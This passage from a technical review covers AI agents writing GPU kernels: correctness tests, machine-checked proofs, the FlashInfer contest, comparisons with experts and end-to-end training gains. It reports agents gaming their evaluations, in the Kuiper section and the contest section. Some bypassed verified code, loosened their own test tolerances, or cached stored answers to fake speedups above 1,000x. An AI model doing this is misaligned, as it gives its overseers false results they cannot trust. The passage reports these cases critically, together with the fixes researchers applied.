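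One of the bugs shows why input shape matters. A softmax kernel handles a row in blocks whose length is a power of two and has to fill any leftover slots. It should fill them with −∞, whose exponential is 0, but the buggy kernel used 0, whose exponential is 1, so every empty slot added 1 to the row's total. A row of 256 numbers fills its block exactly and gives the right answer, while a row of three leaves a slot empty. The kernel failed 13 of 30 random cases but none of the ten with regular shapes.

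Some of the other bugs are less convincing examples. One kernel for GELU, a common nonlinear function, left out a factor of 0.5 and returned twice the correct values. KernelBench's tolerance would catch this on ordinary inputs, so the fixed-shape test Sarkar used for comparison must have been very loose. Sarkar also chose the bugs from known error patterns instead of collecting them from models, so the study doesn't show how often models make them.

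*AgentKernelArena* (Younesian, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) tested kernels written by coding agents. The benchmark, from the chip maker AMD, has 196 tasks in Triton and HIP, AMD's counterpart to CUDA. The agents could see several input shapes while they worked, and the researchers then tried eight new configurations per task, such as a batch of one or a dimension of 131. The table gives the share of the agents' kernels that were still correct where the original code was, across eight combinations of agent and model.

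| The agent's task | Still correct on unseen inputs |
|---|---|
| Speed up an existing HIP kernel | 93.6–100% |
| Speed up an existing Triton kernel | 90.9–99.4% |
| Write a HIP kernel from a PyTorch program | 59.7–90.3% |

Agents that started from a working kernel mostly kept its ability to handle different shapes, but those that started from PyTorch often hard-coded the dimensions they had seen. A kernel for one shape can be useful if the surrounding program never sends it another, but the restriction is dangerous if it isn't declared. The models tested, which included Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, are no longer the newest, but the same test would work on any model's kernels.

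### Better tests

Agarwal and colleagues propose measuring the error relative to the size of the correct output:

relative error = ‖k − r‖ ÷ ‖r‖

where ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of squares over the whole tensor. An output of zeros has an error of exactly 1, or 100 percent, however small the correct values are, and the researchers accept at most 2 percent. Taking the ratio over the whole tensor avoids a trap they had fallen into themselves. When they divided element by element, a few correct values close to zero made three sound convolution kernels look wrong by a factor of 10¹¹.

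They also check what fraction of the output a kernel has written, and test invariants, which are properties that any correct output must have. For softmax, each row must sum to 1. This test catches both faulty kernels, but an invariant is not enough on its own. A kernel that ignored its input and wrote 1/393,216 everywhere would pass the test despite a relative error of about 28 percent on this task.

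Setting a tolerance by hand for each operation is difficult. *KernelAudit* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) instead derives it from the reference program. It runs the program in FP32 and again in 64-bit arithmetic, and uses the difference to estimate how much rounding error is normal for that input. A new kernel may differ from the FP32 result by up to about four times that estimate. If this limit is too large to be meaningful, the audit neither passes nor fails the kernel.

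The audit also checks whether a kernel relies on a forbidden library function. It replaces the function's result with random noise and reruns the program. If the final output changes, the program depended on the library.

Li, Song and colleagues used this audit to assess six existing validators on 716 kernels. Of the kernels that a validator accepted and the audit could classify, 51.7 to 66.9 percent failed. The failures include forbidden library calls and timing tricks, and the researchers built some of the kernels as test cases, so these figures don't estimate how often AI-written kernels compute wrong answers. The validators also rejected 5 to 12 percent of the kernels that passed the audit.

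Because the audit is strict, it covers fewer tasks than the existing validators. When the researchers used it to select one kernel per task, it accepted one for only 62 of 232 tasks (27 percent), and at most two of those 62 were unsafe. The existing validators covered 40 to 90 percent of the tasks, but 15 to 41 percent of the kernels they selected were unsafe.

### Machine-checked proof

A proof covers every input that the specification allows, so it can rule out a kernel that behaves normally until it receives one particular hidden input, which no finite set of tests can do. Martínez and Sorensen had AI agents write kernels in Kuiper, a language for GPU programs built on the verification language F\*. The agents write a specification and a proof along with the code. If the verifier accepts them, Kuiper translates the program into CUDA.

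In matrix multiplication, for example, each thread computes one output by adding up products in a loop. The agent states a loop invariant, which is that after *l* steps the total equals the sum of the first *l* products. The verifier confirms that this is true at the start, when the total is zero, and that each step keeps it true. After the last step, the total must therefore be the complete sum, whatever numbers the matrices contain.

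The agents, running Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7, produced verified kernels for all 100 level 1 tasks of KernelBench. They wrote a kernel that passed the benchmark's tests before writing its specification and proof. When a proof failed, the verifier identified the step it could not confirm, which is more useful than reporting only that the answer is wrong. Much of the effort went into verified parts that could be reused. After the agents finished one loss function (a measure of a model's error), three others took about 60 lines each. A person planned the larger designs and reviewed the results.

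Early on, the agents cheated here too, writing programs that just called PyTorch, bypassed the verified kernel or ran their own tests with looser tolerances. The researchers banned these tricks and scanned every program for commands such as "admit", which tells the verifier to accept a claim without proof.

Kuiper's proofs show that a kernel never accesses memory it shouldn't and that its threads never race. They also relate the output to a mathematical definition of the task. For simple operations such as ReLU, the proof guarantees the exact floating-point result. The paper's text counts 14 such tasks, while its appendix marks 22. For the other tasks, including matrix multiplication and softmax, the proof shows that the formula is right but doesn't bound the rounding error. The left-to-right sum that was off by 53.5 and the Kahan sum satisfy the same specification, so a proved kernel still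 needs a numerical test.

The guarantee has other gaps:

- A specification can describe the wrong computation, so a person has to read it.
- Small pieces of CPU code that connect the kernels to PyTorch are unverified.
- A few technical lemmas in Kuiper have no proof yet.
- A bug in the verifier, the translation to CUDA or NVIDIA's compiler could invalidate the result.

Most of the kernels are also slower than hand-tuned CUDA. But proved kernels can be fast, since LARK's were faster on average than those in tuned libraries. Proving properties of existing CUDA code is harder. Martínez and Sorensen cite ProofWright, which proved 74 percent of level 1 kernels memory-safe and free of races, but only 14 percent equivalent to the PyTorch program.

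### Small errors in a long training run

Each training step starts from the weights the previous step produced, so errors can accumulate. Suppose a kernel adds a small error to a weight at each of 100,000 steps. If the errors are random and independent, they partly cancel, and their sum is typically about 316 (the square root of 100,000) times the size of one error. If they all have the same sign, the sum is 100,000 times the size of one error. A tolerance test can't distinguish the two cases because it measures only the size of the error in a single run.

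Training can tolerate much random error, since each batch of data already gives a noisy estimate of the best update. A consistent bias is more dangerous. The loss may keep falling, and the only visible sign of a problem may be a somewhat worse model at the end.

Rare faults also become likely in a long training run. A kernel that runs 100 times per step executes ten million times on each chip over 100,000 steps. If a race condition corrupts one execution in a million, it will corrupt about ten on each chip. A test with five executions has a 1 in 200,000 chance of catching it.

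Rounding differences can do serious damage even when no kernel is faulty. In one documented case, CUDA Agent's first training run collapsed early because it combined two slightly different computations, one for generating text and one for updating the weights.

A kernel for training also needs a test of its backward pass, because a correct forward output doesn't show that the gradients are correct. KernelBench and METR's modified version of it test only forward passes. METR notes that in real applications, engineers also judge kernels by training stability and the performance of the whole model.

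## How models compare with expert kernel engineers

A kernel that passes every test and beats its baseline may still be worse than one a specialist would have written. "Expert level" can mean that an AI-written kernel beats ordinary code (such as eager PyTorch), the tuned library that a company would otherwise use (such as cuDNN or FlashInfer), or the best specialist given the same time and starting material.

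Few studies compare a model with a specialist on equal terms. METR's RE-Bench gave people and AI agents the same research tasks, one of which was a kernel problem. Most studies compare a new AI-written kernel with a finished human-written one. The engineers may have had months to work on theirs, but the AI could often learn from their code.

### Reproducing AMD's kernels

Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *GEAK*, collected 30 Triton kernels that expert engineers had written for AMD's GPUs. Their agent system, GEAK, wrote correct versions of 19, which ran on average at 0.92 times the speed of the originals. Without the agent loop, Gemini 2.5 Pro got five right and GPT-4.1 none.

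GEAK also attempted 184 kernels adapted from a public benchmark and solved 101 of them on AMD's MI300, with an average speedup of 2.59×. It therefore looked far better or slightly worse than human programmers, depending on whose code it was compared with. Even some of the 30 expert kernels were simple, such as programs that add two arrays or reverse a tensor.

### The FlashInfer contest

A contest in early 2026 offered a harder test. Its page at MLSys (2026), a conference on machine learning systems, lists three tracks, all run on NVIDIA's B200:

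- Fused mixture of experts (MoE), which sends each token to a few specialised sub-networks and multiplies 8-bit matrices there.
- DeepSeek sparse attention, in which an indexer picks the most relevant earlier tokens and an attention kernel reads only those.
- Gated delta net, a form of attention that stores the past in a fixed-size state. It needs one kernel for prefill (reading the prompt) and another for decode (producing the answer token by token).

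Teams had about three months. In a full-agent entry, the agent ran the whole process, and the team had to publish scripts that reproduced the kernel. In an agent-assisted entry, people and agents could work together, and the team submitted the finished code. The organisers judged the two approaches separately and had no category for kernels written entirely by hand, so the contest compared ways of using AI, with FlashInfer's kernels as the human benchmark.

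Kamahori, Gao and colleagues (2026) report in *SyFI Team Wins CUDA Kernel Agent Contest at MLSys 2026* that their University of Washington team placed in three categories of the contest, which had 245 submissions, without writing or editing any kernel code by hand. The team came first in the full-agent category for gated delta net, second in the agent-assisted category for the same track, and third in the full-agent category for sparse attention. It used two agents, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7 and Codex with GPT-5.5. The agents wrote a correct Triton kernel, translated it into CUDA, then profiled and revised it.

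The team's autonomous entry ranked higher than its human-steered one, but the two competed against different entrants, so the ranks don't show which kernel was faster. *Harness Engineering for LLM-Driven GPU Kernel Generation* (Shui, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gives a more direct comparison. Their team at Baidu built all five kernels both autonomously and with human steering, and timed them on the same workloads. The speedups in brackets are relative to FlashInfer.

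| Kernel | FlashInfer (µs) | Full-agent (µs) | Agent-assisted (µs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse attention | 331.7 | 22.8 (14.54×) | 11.2 (29.68×) |
| Sparse attention indexer | 124.4 | 32.7 (3.81×) | 6.9 (18.05×) |
| Gated delta net, prefill | 712.2 | 688.9 (1.03×) | 52.0 (13.70×) |
| Fused MoE | 463.9 | 1,742.6 (0.27×) | 286.3 (1.62×) |
| Gated delta net, decode | 6.9 | 8.4 (0.83×) | 6.2 (1.12×) |

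FlashInfer was clearly a stronger baseline for some kernels than for others. A library kernel that a team can beat by a factor of 30 had probably received little tuning for these workloads. The decode kernel for gated delta net left almost no room for improvement, so the 1.12× speedup there may be the more impressive result.

Human help made every kernel faster, by a factor of 1.35 to 13.25. But the runs with and without human help also differed in their software and amount of search. The full-agent runs used a separate evolutionary system, LoongFlow, and stopped after ten iterations on each gated delta net kernel and 40 on the MoE kernel. Other autonomous agents did much better on the same problems. In *AVO*, NVIDIA's agent worked on fused MoE alone for 24 hours and reached 1.60× over the FlashInfer-Bench reference, on 19 workloads that appear to be the contest's own. Baidu's full-agent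 result of 0.27× is therefore weak evidence about the limits of autonomous agents in general.

*Agentic Kernel Optimization* (Luo, Li et al., 2026) reports the best MoE result among these teams. The team, at the Chinese company Intellifusion, wrote no CUDA by hand and scored 1.71× over FlashInfer in the official evaluation. The top listed score in the agent-assisted track was 1.68×, but prize rules related to US export controls kept the team off the list of winners. Its agents, all running Claude Opus 4.6, used about 1.05 billion tokens on this kernel and 1.9 billion on all three kernels the team submitted.

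Developers have since used contest methods on other software. LMSYS's *Agent-Assisted SGLang Development* (2026) describes a project that applies the workflow of another winning entry, kernel-design-agents, to SGLang's kernels.

### What people still supplied

The teams that wrote no kernel code still did a lot of work building the harness, deciding what counted as correct and fast, and stopping the agents from cheating. Luo and colleagues saw speedups above 1,000× in early MoE runs because the agent exploited the benchmark's reuse of input tensors by returning stored answers from the second run onwards. The team then banned such caches in every agent's instructions. Baidu's indexer passed its usual three random trials, but further trials exposed rare errors, so the team had to identify a more conservative version as a fallback.

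People also chose the direction of the search. For its agent-assisted entry, the Washington team mostly gave one-sentence suggestions, such as using tensor cores or adapting the schedule to small inputs. Baidu's engineers did more, collecting reference kernels, switching between GPT and Claude models when progress stalled, changing programming languages, and deciding which candidates to keep.

Luo and colleagues describe three recurring failures that people had to correct. The agents kept making small changes after progress had stopped. They sometimes abandoned a good optimisation because an unrelated bug had appeared at the same time. They also searched too little for existing work that could have helped.

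The first of these failures probably cost another team a prize. Shin, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Technical Report*, describe their agent-assisted entry for gated delta net, whose state S changes with every token:

S′ = gS + kδᵀ, where δ = β(v − kᵀgS)

Here k and v are the token's key and value, g sets how much of the old state remains, and β sets how much the token changes it. For a query q, the output is qᵀS′. The team rewrote this as qᵀ(gS) + δ(qᵀk), which avoids a second pass over the updated state. The agents also improved data movement and divided the state among more threads. These changes helped a great deal at first, but the kernel still processed tokens one at a time, because each update depends on the previous state.

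The leading teams grouped tokens into chunks and rewrote the updates within each chunk as matrix products for the tensor cores. Shin and colleagues' prefill kernel took about 239 microseconds in the official evaluation, compared with about 61 in the first-placed team's public records and 52 reported by the third-placed team. The gap shows that hundreds of sensible local changes can fail to address the main problem. It does not prove that the chunked design was beyond AI, because the Washington team's agents also wrote a chunked kernel, with people giving directions.

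The team also overestimated its decode kernel. The kernel ran 1.98 times as fast as FlashInfer in tests on a cloud service, but only 0.80 times as fast in an official evaluation. Its time fell from 14.8 microseconds in the cloud tests to 8.1 in the evaluation, while FlashInfer's fell from 29.3 to 6.6, so the cloud tests had understated the expert kernel's speed by more than the team's own.

Luo, Shui, Shin and their colleagues all found that someone had to redirect the agents, but they differ on how much that person needs to know. Luo and colleagues conclude that "deep CUDA expertise is not always required", because limited knowledge can be enough to spot a promising direction. Shui and colleagues consider expert directions and good reference kernels still critical for reliable results, and Shin and colleagues also stress human interpretation and the choice of algorithm. The Baidu and Intellifusion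 teams relied on models from early 2026.

### Attention, the hard case

Attention is one of the most heavily tuned operations in AI, so it leaves little room for easy gains. AVO's week-long search, which ran without human intervention, produced a forward-pass kernel that reached up to 1,668 trillion operations per second on the B200, about 74 percent of the chip's bf16 peak. NVIDIA's researchers compared it with the two best human-written alternatives, cuDNN 9.19.1 and FlashAttention-4:

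| Type of attention | Gain over cuDNN | Gain over FlashAttention-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Each token attends only to earlier ones | 0.4–3.5% | 5.0–10.5% |
| No masking, long sequences | 1.8–2.4% | not given as a range |
| No masking, short sequences | within measurement noise | within measurement noise |

The agent then adapted the kernel in about 30 minutes to grouped-query attention, in which several query heads share the same keys and values. The adapted version was up to 7.0 percent faster than cuDNN and 9.3 percent faster than FlashAttention-4.

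These small gains persisted outside the original test set. The researchers tried the first kernel on 80 combinations of batch size, sequence length and masking, most of which the search had never used. It beat FlashAttention-4 in 74 of them and cuDNN in 68, with average gains of 3.0 and 10.0 percent. cuDNN was the faster of the two human-written kernels in the original set but the slower on average in the larger one.

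In March 2026, AVO beat the best available kernel, and in that sense it was above expert level. It did not show that an agent could have produced such a kernel without the experts, because its reference library included FlashAttention-4's source code and its kernel initially copied that design's division of registers. The researchers tested the search without that library only on other kernels. AVO is best described as having taken a week to improve a design that specialists had spent months on. A specialist given another week might have improved it too. Stashuk and colleagues' fixed-shift kernel, for instance, also beat FlashAttention-4.

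### Carrying out a design and inventing one

A kernel can be slow because its design is poor or because a good design is poorly implemented. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) try to separate these causes in *D2K-Bench*. They ran each model twice on 26 tasks for which experts had written fast kernels. Most of the tasks involved attention, mixtures of experts or number formats. The model received only the task in one run, and in the other it also received an explanation of the expert's algorithm, data flow and low-level techniques. It never saw the expert's code and had to write its own in Triton within 350 turns.

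One task comes from Muon, a method for updating a model's weights during training. It repeatedly changes a large rectangular matrix X:

R = XXᵀ
X′ = (aI + bR + cR²)X

The direct method takes five steps, each with two multiplications involving the full rectangular matrix X, for a total of ten. In one workload, X has 4,096 rows and 11,008 columns, while R is only 4,096 by 4,096. The expert design instead combines several steps into one small square matrix Q and updates R directly from its old value. It multiplies Q by X only after the second step and at the end. The first of these multiplications lets it recompute R, because rounding errors build up. This leaves four large multiplications. Even given this design, a model still has to write kernels that compute only half of each symmetric matrix and keep the tensor cores busy.

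The speeds below are geometric means relative to the first correct kernels that Claude Fable 5 wrote. A task without a valid solution counts as 0.5. In a separate run, each model wrote a design without guidance, and another language model scored it against the expert's design.

| | Design score (of 100) | Speed without guidance | Speed with guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 73 | 2.68 | 3.33 |
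| Claude Opus 4.8 | 67 | 1.38 | 2.31 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 72 | 1.31 | 2.01 |
| Kimi K3 | 63 | 1.16 | 1.38 |
| GLM-5.3 | 59 | 1.18 | 1.34 |
| Human experts | – | 2.33 | – |

GPT-6 Astra's kernels were 15 percent faster than the experts' without any guidance and 43 percent faster with it. Claude Opus 4.8 needed the guidance to match the experts, and the other three models' kernels were still slower even when the models had the whole design.

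GPT-5.6 Sol's written designs scored almost as high as GPT-6 Astra's, but its unguided kernels were only half as fast. This suggests that the newer model is better mostly at turning a plan into efficient code. When Li and colleagues added the three levels of guidance one at a time, GPT-6 Astra gained most from being given the algorithm, so it still mainly lacked better ideas. The design scores are rough, though, because a language model assigned them based on how closely each design matched one expert's solution.

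There are also two reasons to be cautious about concluding that the models were more inventive than human experts. The expert kernels came from public projects such as vLLM and FlashAttention, so the models may have learned the designs in training. Each expert kernel also had to serve all the workloads in its task, while the models knew the exact test shapes and could tune for them. But GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol had the same advantages, so these don't explain the large gap between them. The newest models may not need the constant redirection that the earlier teams' agents did.

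### Below the level of Triton

In *AI as a Compiler*, Costa, Castes and colleagues (2026) had GPT-6 Astra do a compiler's job by translating finished Triton kernels directly into the assembly-like PTX. This compares the model mainly with the team that built Triton's compiler. The baseline was strong for ordinary Triton code because the researchers rewrote some kernels to make them faster and tuned all of them for each GPU.

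On 12 common operations and three GPUs, the model's code ran at 0.83 to 2.23 times Triton's speed. Simple elementwise kernels were within about 1 percent of Triton's speed, because Triton already handles them well. The model gained most where it could rearrange data in ways that Triton's compiler doesn't. In convolution, for example, neighbouring outputs need many of the same inputs, and the model's code reused them instead of loading them again.

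Ten kernels from recent research papers gave larger gains, up to 3.34× for BitDelta, a method that stores a fine-tuned model's changes to its weights as single bits. The AI-written code unpacked the bits directly into the form tensor cores need. In FlashAttention, it gave each thread a complete row of scores, so threads no longer had to exchange partial results for the softmax. This made the kernel 1.37 times as fast as the Triton version, although the average over five runs was 1.24×. It was probably still much slower than FlashAttention-4, whose best lead over a Triton version was much larger.

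The result is recent, even for this field. In a comparison on 16-bit matrix multiplication, GPT-5.4 reached 0.73 times Triton's speed, GPT-5.5 reached 0.87, GPT-5.6 Sol reached 0.97, and GPT-6 Astra was the first to match it. The model also correctly translated random programs of about 150 lines that implemented no familiar algorithm, so it was not just reciting known kernels. When a kernel was named for ReLU but its comments specified GELU, the model followed the code.

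### Where models still do badly

Large, plain matrix multiplications remain difficult for models, probably because vendors have tuned them for so long. On the H100, GPT-6 Astra's 16-bit version ran at 0.83 times the speed of Triton's, although its 8-bit version was 1.61 times as fast. For long inputs, Intellifusion's MoE kernel used human-written multiplication code from CUTLASS, NVIDIA's template library, because it was 2 to 7 percent faster than the agents' own. On the longest input, the kernel's two multiplications took 78 percent of the running time.

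Agents can also fail to beat serving kernels that specialists have already tuned. In 11-hour runs on an H100, AVO beat the reference on 60 percent of the workloads for one decode kernel. It beat the reference on only 10.5 percent for the prefill kernel of multi-head latent attention, which stores keys and values in compressed form. These runs used Claude Opus 4.6, and a newer model might do better.

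Kernels that come with a proof are much slower if the verifier doesn't support the newest instructions. Costa and colleagues used Volta, a tool that compares the formulas two GPU programs compute. When every kernel had to pass the original version of Volta, matrix multiplication on the B200 fell from 1.03 to 0.24 times Triton's speed, and FlashAttention fell from 1.37 to 0.78. The researchers then added support for many of the missing instructions, and Volta verified the code the model had written without this restriction for ten of the 12 common operations and six of the ten research kernels. The additions increased the verifier code that users have to trust from 42,000 to 60,000 lines. Volta still can't verify atomic updates, in which several threads change the same number in memory, or code whose path depends on the input values.

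## From a faster kernel to a faster training run

A kernel can be faster than the best specialist's version and still hardly shorten a training run. The time saved depends on how much faster the new kernel is and what share of the run's time the old kernel took.

### Amdahl's law

Suppose a kernel takes a share *s* of a run's time, and a new version is σ times as fast. The kernel's part shrinks to *s*/σ, while everything else still takes 1 − *s*. As a fraction of the old time, the new running time is (1 − s) + s/σ. Subtracting this from 1 gives

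time saved = s × (1 − 1/σ)

Amdahl's law, from a 1967 argument by the computer architect Gene Amdahl, limits how much a faster kernel can shorten a training run. If a kernel takes 10 percent of the run's time, doubling its speed saves 5 percent. Making it a hundred times as fast saves 9.9 percent, and no speedup can save more than 10 percent. If several kernels improve, their savings add up.

The formula assumes that operations run one after another. On a large cluster they often overlap, and a faster kernel can then save either less or more time than the formula predicts.

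### AlphaEvolve and Gemini

AlphaEvolve made a matrix multiplication kernel 23 percent faster, which cut Gemini's training time by 1 percent, according to Novikov and colleagues. By Amdahl's law, the original kernel took up about 5 percent of the training time (0.01 ÷ (1 − 1/1.23)). Even an infinitely fast version would have saved only that much.

The gain came from better tile sizes. Large tiles reuse data better, but they can waste work at the edges of a matrix, so the best size depends on the matrix's shape. For example, if a kernel pads a dimension of 1,100 to a whole number of tiles, tiles of 512 cover 1,536 positions and waste 28 percent of them. Tiles of 128 cover 1,152 and waste less than 5 percent, but the kernel has to read its inputs from memory more often. The best size also depends on the chip's multiplication unit, the memory that neighbouring operations need, any operations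 fused into the kernel, and the compiler.

Google's engineers previously chose tile sizes either by timing many sizes for each shape, which interrupted research whenever a shape changed, or by writing a general rule by hand, which was difficult because so many factors interact. AlphaEvolve searched for a better rule.

In *Some comments on AlphaEvolve*, the computer scientist Ernest Davis (2025) found the efficiency gains impressive but said Google had published too little for an in-depth evaluation. In particular, Google gave no breakdown of the other 95 percent of the run.

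### The addressable fraction

Agarwal and colleagues measured such a breakdown for seven workloads, using bf16 on A100 GPUs. They sorted the kernels by name and counted cuBLAS matrix multiplications, FlashAttention and cuDNN convolutions as "already optimal". Elementwise operations, normalisations, softmax, sums and table lookups made up the addressable fraction, the share of running time that generated kernels could plausibly speed up.

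| Workload | Already optimal | Addressable | "Realistic" saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70B language model, inference | 85.9% | 8.9% | 1.32% |
| 14B language model, training | 64.4% | 16.1% | 2.39% |
| 14B language model, inference | 79.8% | 16.8% | 2.49% |
| Recommender, training | 32.5% | 41.9% | 6.21% |
| Image classifier, inference | 36.8% | 46.1% | – |
| Image classifier, training | 29.0% | 55.3% | – |
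| Recommender, inference | 37.4% | 58.2% | 8.63% |

The larger language model has the smaller addressable fraction because its matrices are bigger, so it spends a larger share of its time multiplying them. Four cuBLAS kernels account for 82.8 percent of its running time. A recommender does much less multiplication and spends more time looking up entries in large tables.

Every figure in the last column is the addressable fraction multiplied by 0.148. That factor comes from 12 recommender tasks that the researchers wrote themselves. Generated kernels beat the fastest PyTorch version on five of the tasks (41.7 percent), with a median speedup of 1.552×, and 0.417 × (1 − 1/1.552) is 0.148. The figures for language models are therefore based on a result for recommender kernels. The researchers had earlier assumed a 37 percent success rate and a 1.235× speedup, based on general KernelBench tasks.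 Those numbers give a factor of 0.070, which would lower the saving in transformer training from 2.39 to about 1.1 percent. The paper's abstract also gives roughly 1 percent as the realistic gain for transformers.

Both factors assume that the success rate per kernel also holds per second of running time. This is risky for the recommender, where one lookup kernel takes 37.4 percent of inference time. Making that kernel 1.552 times as fast would alone save 13 percent of inference time. If the model failed to improve it, speeding up the other addressable kernels by the same amount would save only about 3 percent. The 8.63 percent figure lies between these two outcomes.

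The optimiser step, which updates the weights, took another 18.2 percent of transformer training time. Agarwal and colleagues consider it impossible to speed up. For each of 14.7 billion weights, the chip reads the weight and its gradient and writes the new weight, six bytes in all. Moving the total of 88 GB at a realistic bandwidth of 1.5 TB per second would take 59 milliseconds, close to the 56 milliseconds they measured.

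The 18.2 percent share is specific to that set-up, though. The optimiser runs once per step regardless of how many tokens the step processes, and these figures imply that a whole step took only about 0.3 seconds. With ten times as many tokens per step, the optimiser's share would fall to about 2 percent. Common optimisers such as Adam move more data per weight because they also keep running averages, but large training runs usually split that work among many chips.

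### Are the largest kernels already optimal?

The low figures for transformers depend on the assumption that nobody can improve the matrix multiplication and attention kernels. Agarwal and colleagues assigned kernels to this group by name, without testing whether each one could be made faster.

AI has since improved on some of these kernels. AlphaEvolve's 23 percent gain was in matrix multiplication, and the attention kernels in *AVO* beat both cuDNN and FlashAttention-4. *Ask, Don't Equip* (2026) reports larger gains for batches of sequences with different lengths, which are also common in training. On three such mixes, agent-written attention kernels were 1.33 to 1.50 times as fast as the best of FlashAttention-4, cuDNN and FlashInfer. On a longer-running mix, they were only 2 percent faster, and in most of the text-generation cases they were slower than the best library. One remaining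 gap came from a copy involving the host processor, which delayed each call by about 38 microseconds. Removing the copy made the agents' kernel as fast as the competition.

The performance of expert kernels also varies with input shape. In *Benchmarking Attention for Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), a study of models that process tables, FlashAttention-4 was generally slower than cuDNN on a B200 when attention ran along the columns of a table and when sequences were long.

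Small improvements to these large kernels would save more time than much bigger improvements elsewhere. In the 14B training profile, making the "already optimal" kernels 5 percent faster would save 3.1 percent of the time, while the paper's realistic estimate for all the addressable kernels is 2.39 percent.

The assumption is still reasonable for the workload that Agarwal and colleagues profiled. NVIDIA has been tuning its libraries for the A100 since 2020, and generated kernels still tend to be slower than those libraries on large, plain matrix multiplications. But the assumption fits newer chips and model designs less well.

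Fusion also makes the two groups harder to separate, because it can combine an operation from each. *KernelEvolve* (2025) describes a case study at Meta in which an agent system fused a matrix multiplication with a normalisation. Most of the tested configurations became 1.2 to 2.0 times as fast. A profile would have listed the multiplication as optimal and the normalisation as addressable, and would not have shown the gain from combining them.

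### Mixture-of-experts models and low precision

Both of Agarwal and colleagues' language models are dense, so every token passes through all the weights. A mixture-of-experts model routes each token to only a few sub-networks. This replaces some large matrix multiplications with many small ones and adds the work of sorting and moving tokens. In *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026), NVIDIA's engineers report that matrix multiplication takes about 70 percent of the running time for the dense model Llama-3 405B, but less than 50 percent for the mixture-of-experts model DeepSeek-V3. Routing and sorting tokens add about 9 percent to the time of a DeepSeek-V3 layer, even after optimisation.

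Lower precision also reduces the share of a training step spent on multiplication. If multiplications take 70 percent of a bf16 step and become four times as fast in a 4-bit format, they take only 37 percent of the new step. When NVIDIA's engineers switched DeepSeek-V3 from bf16 to FP8 on GB200 chips, the tensor cores' peak speed doubled, but training became only 22 percent faster. By Amdahl's law, doubling the speed of about 36 percent of the step would give the same gain. Extra kernels that convert numbers to 8 bits used up some of the time saved.

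In *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining*, Hu (2026) tried to remove such conversion overhead with custom kernels for an 8-billion-parameter model. In NVIDIA's 4-bit format, one of the scale factors normally depends on the largest value in the whole tensor, so every thread block has to finish before the next multiplication can start. Hu's fastest version computes the scales separately for each tile, inside the kernel that needs them.

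| Training method | Tokens per second per GPU |
|---|---|
| bf16 | 18,800 |
| NVIDIA's own 4-bit software | 27,600 |
| Hu's fastest fused kernels | 37,900 |

The fused kernels trained the model 37 percent faster than NVIDIA's 4-bit software, although both had the same nominal arithmetic speed available. But some of this gain came from sacrificing accuracy. A slightly slower version of Hu's method, at 37,200 tokens per second, finished with a training loss 2.11 percent above bf16's, compared with 1.34 percent for NVIDIA's software. A developer might have to train on more tokens to make up the difference, which would reduce the time saved.

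### NVIDIA's fused kernels

The end-to-end gain can also differ greatly from the kernel's own speedup. NVIDIA's *Boosting MoE Training Throughput with Advanced Fusion Kernels* describes new kernels for the expert layers of mixture-of-experts models. The new kernels are 1.3 to 2 times as fast as unfused versions. End-to-end training was up to 8 percent faster for DeepSeek-V3 and up to 93 percent faster for GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open-weight model. NVIDIA doesn't credit AI with writing these kernels, but they are a good guide to what better kernels can do for a training run.

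Part of the gain comes from less memory traffic. An expert layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix, combines the two halves of the result, converts the output to fewer bits and multiplies again. Normally, different thread blocks compute the two halves, so both have to go to main memory before another kernel can combine them. NVIDIA's engineers rearranged the columns of the weight matrix so that each thread block computes matching pieces of both halves and can combine and convert them before writing anything to main memory.

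The new kernels also stop the GPU from waiting for the host processor. The number of tokens each expert receives depends on the data, so the GPU computes it during each step. In the older software, the host needed this number before it could launch the multiplications. The new kernels read it directly from GPU memory, so the host can record the whole step in advance as a CUDA graph, a fixed sequence of kernels that it can launch with a single command.

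Amdahl's law shows that faster kernels cannot account for all of GPT-OSS's 93 percent gain in training speed. The forward pass through these kernels is up to 1.3 times as fast, and the backward pass up to 2.1 times. If the backward pass originally took twice as long as the forward pass, the two together become at most 1.74 times as fast, so even a training step made up entirely of these kernels would speed up by at most 74 percent. The rest of the gain must come from less waiting and more overlap between computation and communication.

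NVIDIA doesn't explain why DeepSeek-V3 gained so much less. The model was probably better tuned at the start, since NVIDIA's engineers had already made it 10 percent faster by using CUDA graphs for the parts of each layer with fixed sizes. GPT-OSS is also smaller, so its kernels finish sooner and launch delays matter more. If the host needs five microseconds to launch each kernel and the kernel runs for four, making the kernel twice as fast saves no time.

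### Larger gains on less tuned software

In May 2026, Novikov and colleagues reported that the payments company Klarna had used AlphaEvolve to double the training speed of one of its largest transformer models while improving the model's quality. Schrödinger, a drug-discovery software company, trained and ran models of the forces between atoms about four times as fast.

Doubling training speed means halving training time. At Google, AlphaEvolve's faster kernel had cut training time by 1 percent. Klarna's gain was most likely larger because its software had more room for improvement and because AlphaEvolve changed more than kernels there. A kernel that computes the same function faster does not make a model better, so the improvement in quality suggests changes to the model or its training procedure. Google did not publish the original code or a profile for either company, so neither result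 shows how much faster kernels contributed.

Less mature hardware also leaves more room for improvement. *Scalable Pretraining of Large Mixture of Experts Language Models* (Vooturi, Kalamkar and colleagues, 2026) describes training models on Aurora, a supercomputer with Intel GPUs. Custom kernels for the expert layers and a new way of dividing the optimiser's work among chips together made training up to 1.71 times as fast.

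### Communication and waiting

Model FLOPs utilisation (MFU) roughly shows how much time a training run loses overall. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends aiming for more than 40 percent, but large mixture-of-experts models often fall well short. In NVIDIA's benchmarks, Qwen3-235B reached 320 trillion operations per second per H100 in bf16, or 32 percent of the peak. DeepSeek-V3 reached 368 trillion in FP8, only 19 percent of that format's higher peak. These benchmarks also forced the router to spread tokens evenly among the experts, which doesn't happen by itself in real training.

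*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives unusually detailed figures for a real run. Beam is a mixture-of-experts model with 501 billion weights, of which 23.4 billion are active for each token. Its developers pretrained it for 21.9 days on 6,144 GB300 chips. MFU was 21 percent when the run was going smoothly and 18 percent on average. In a later stage with very long inputs, MFU fell to 7.7 percent, partly because the developers' formula leaves out the arithmetic of attention, which is minor for short inputs but large for long ones.

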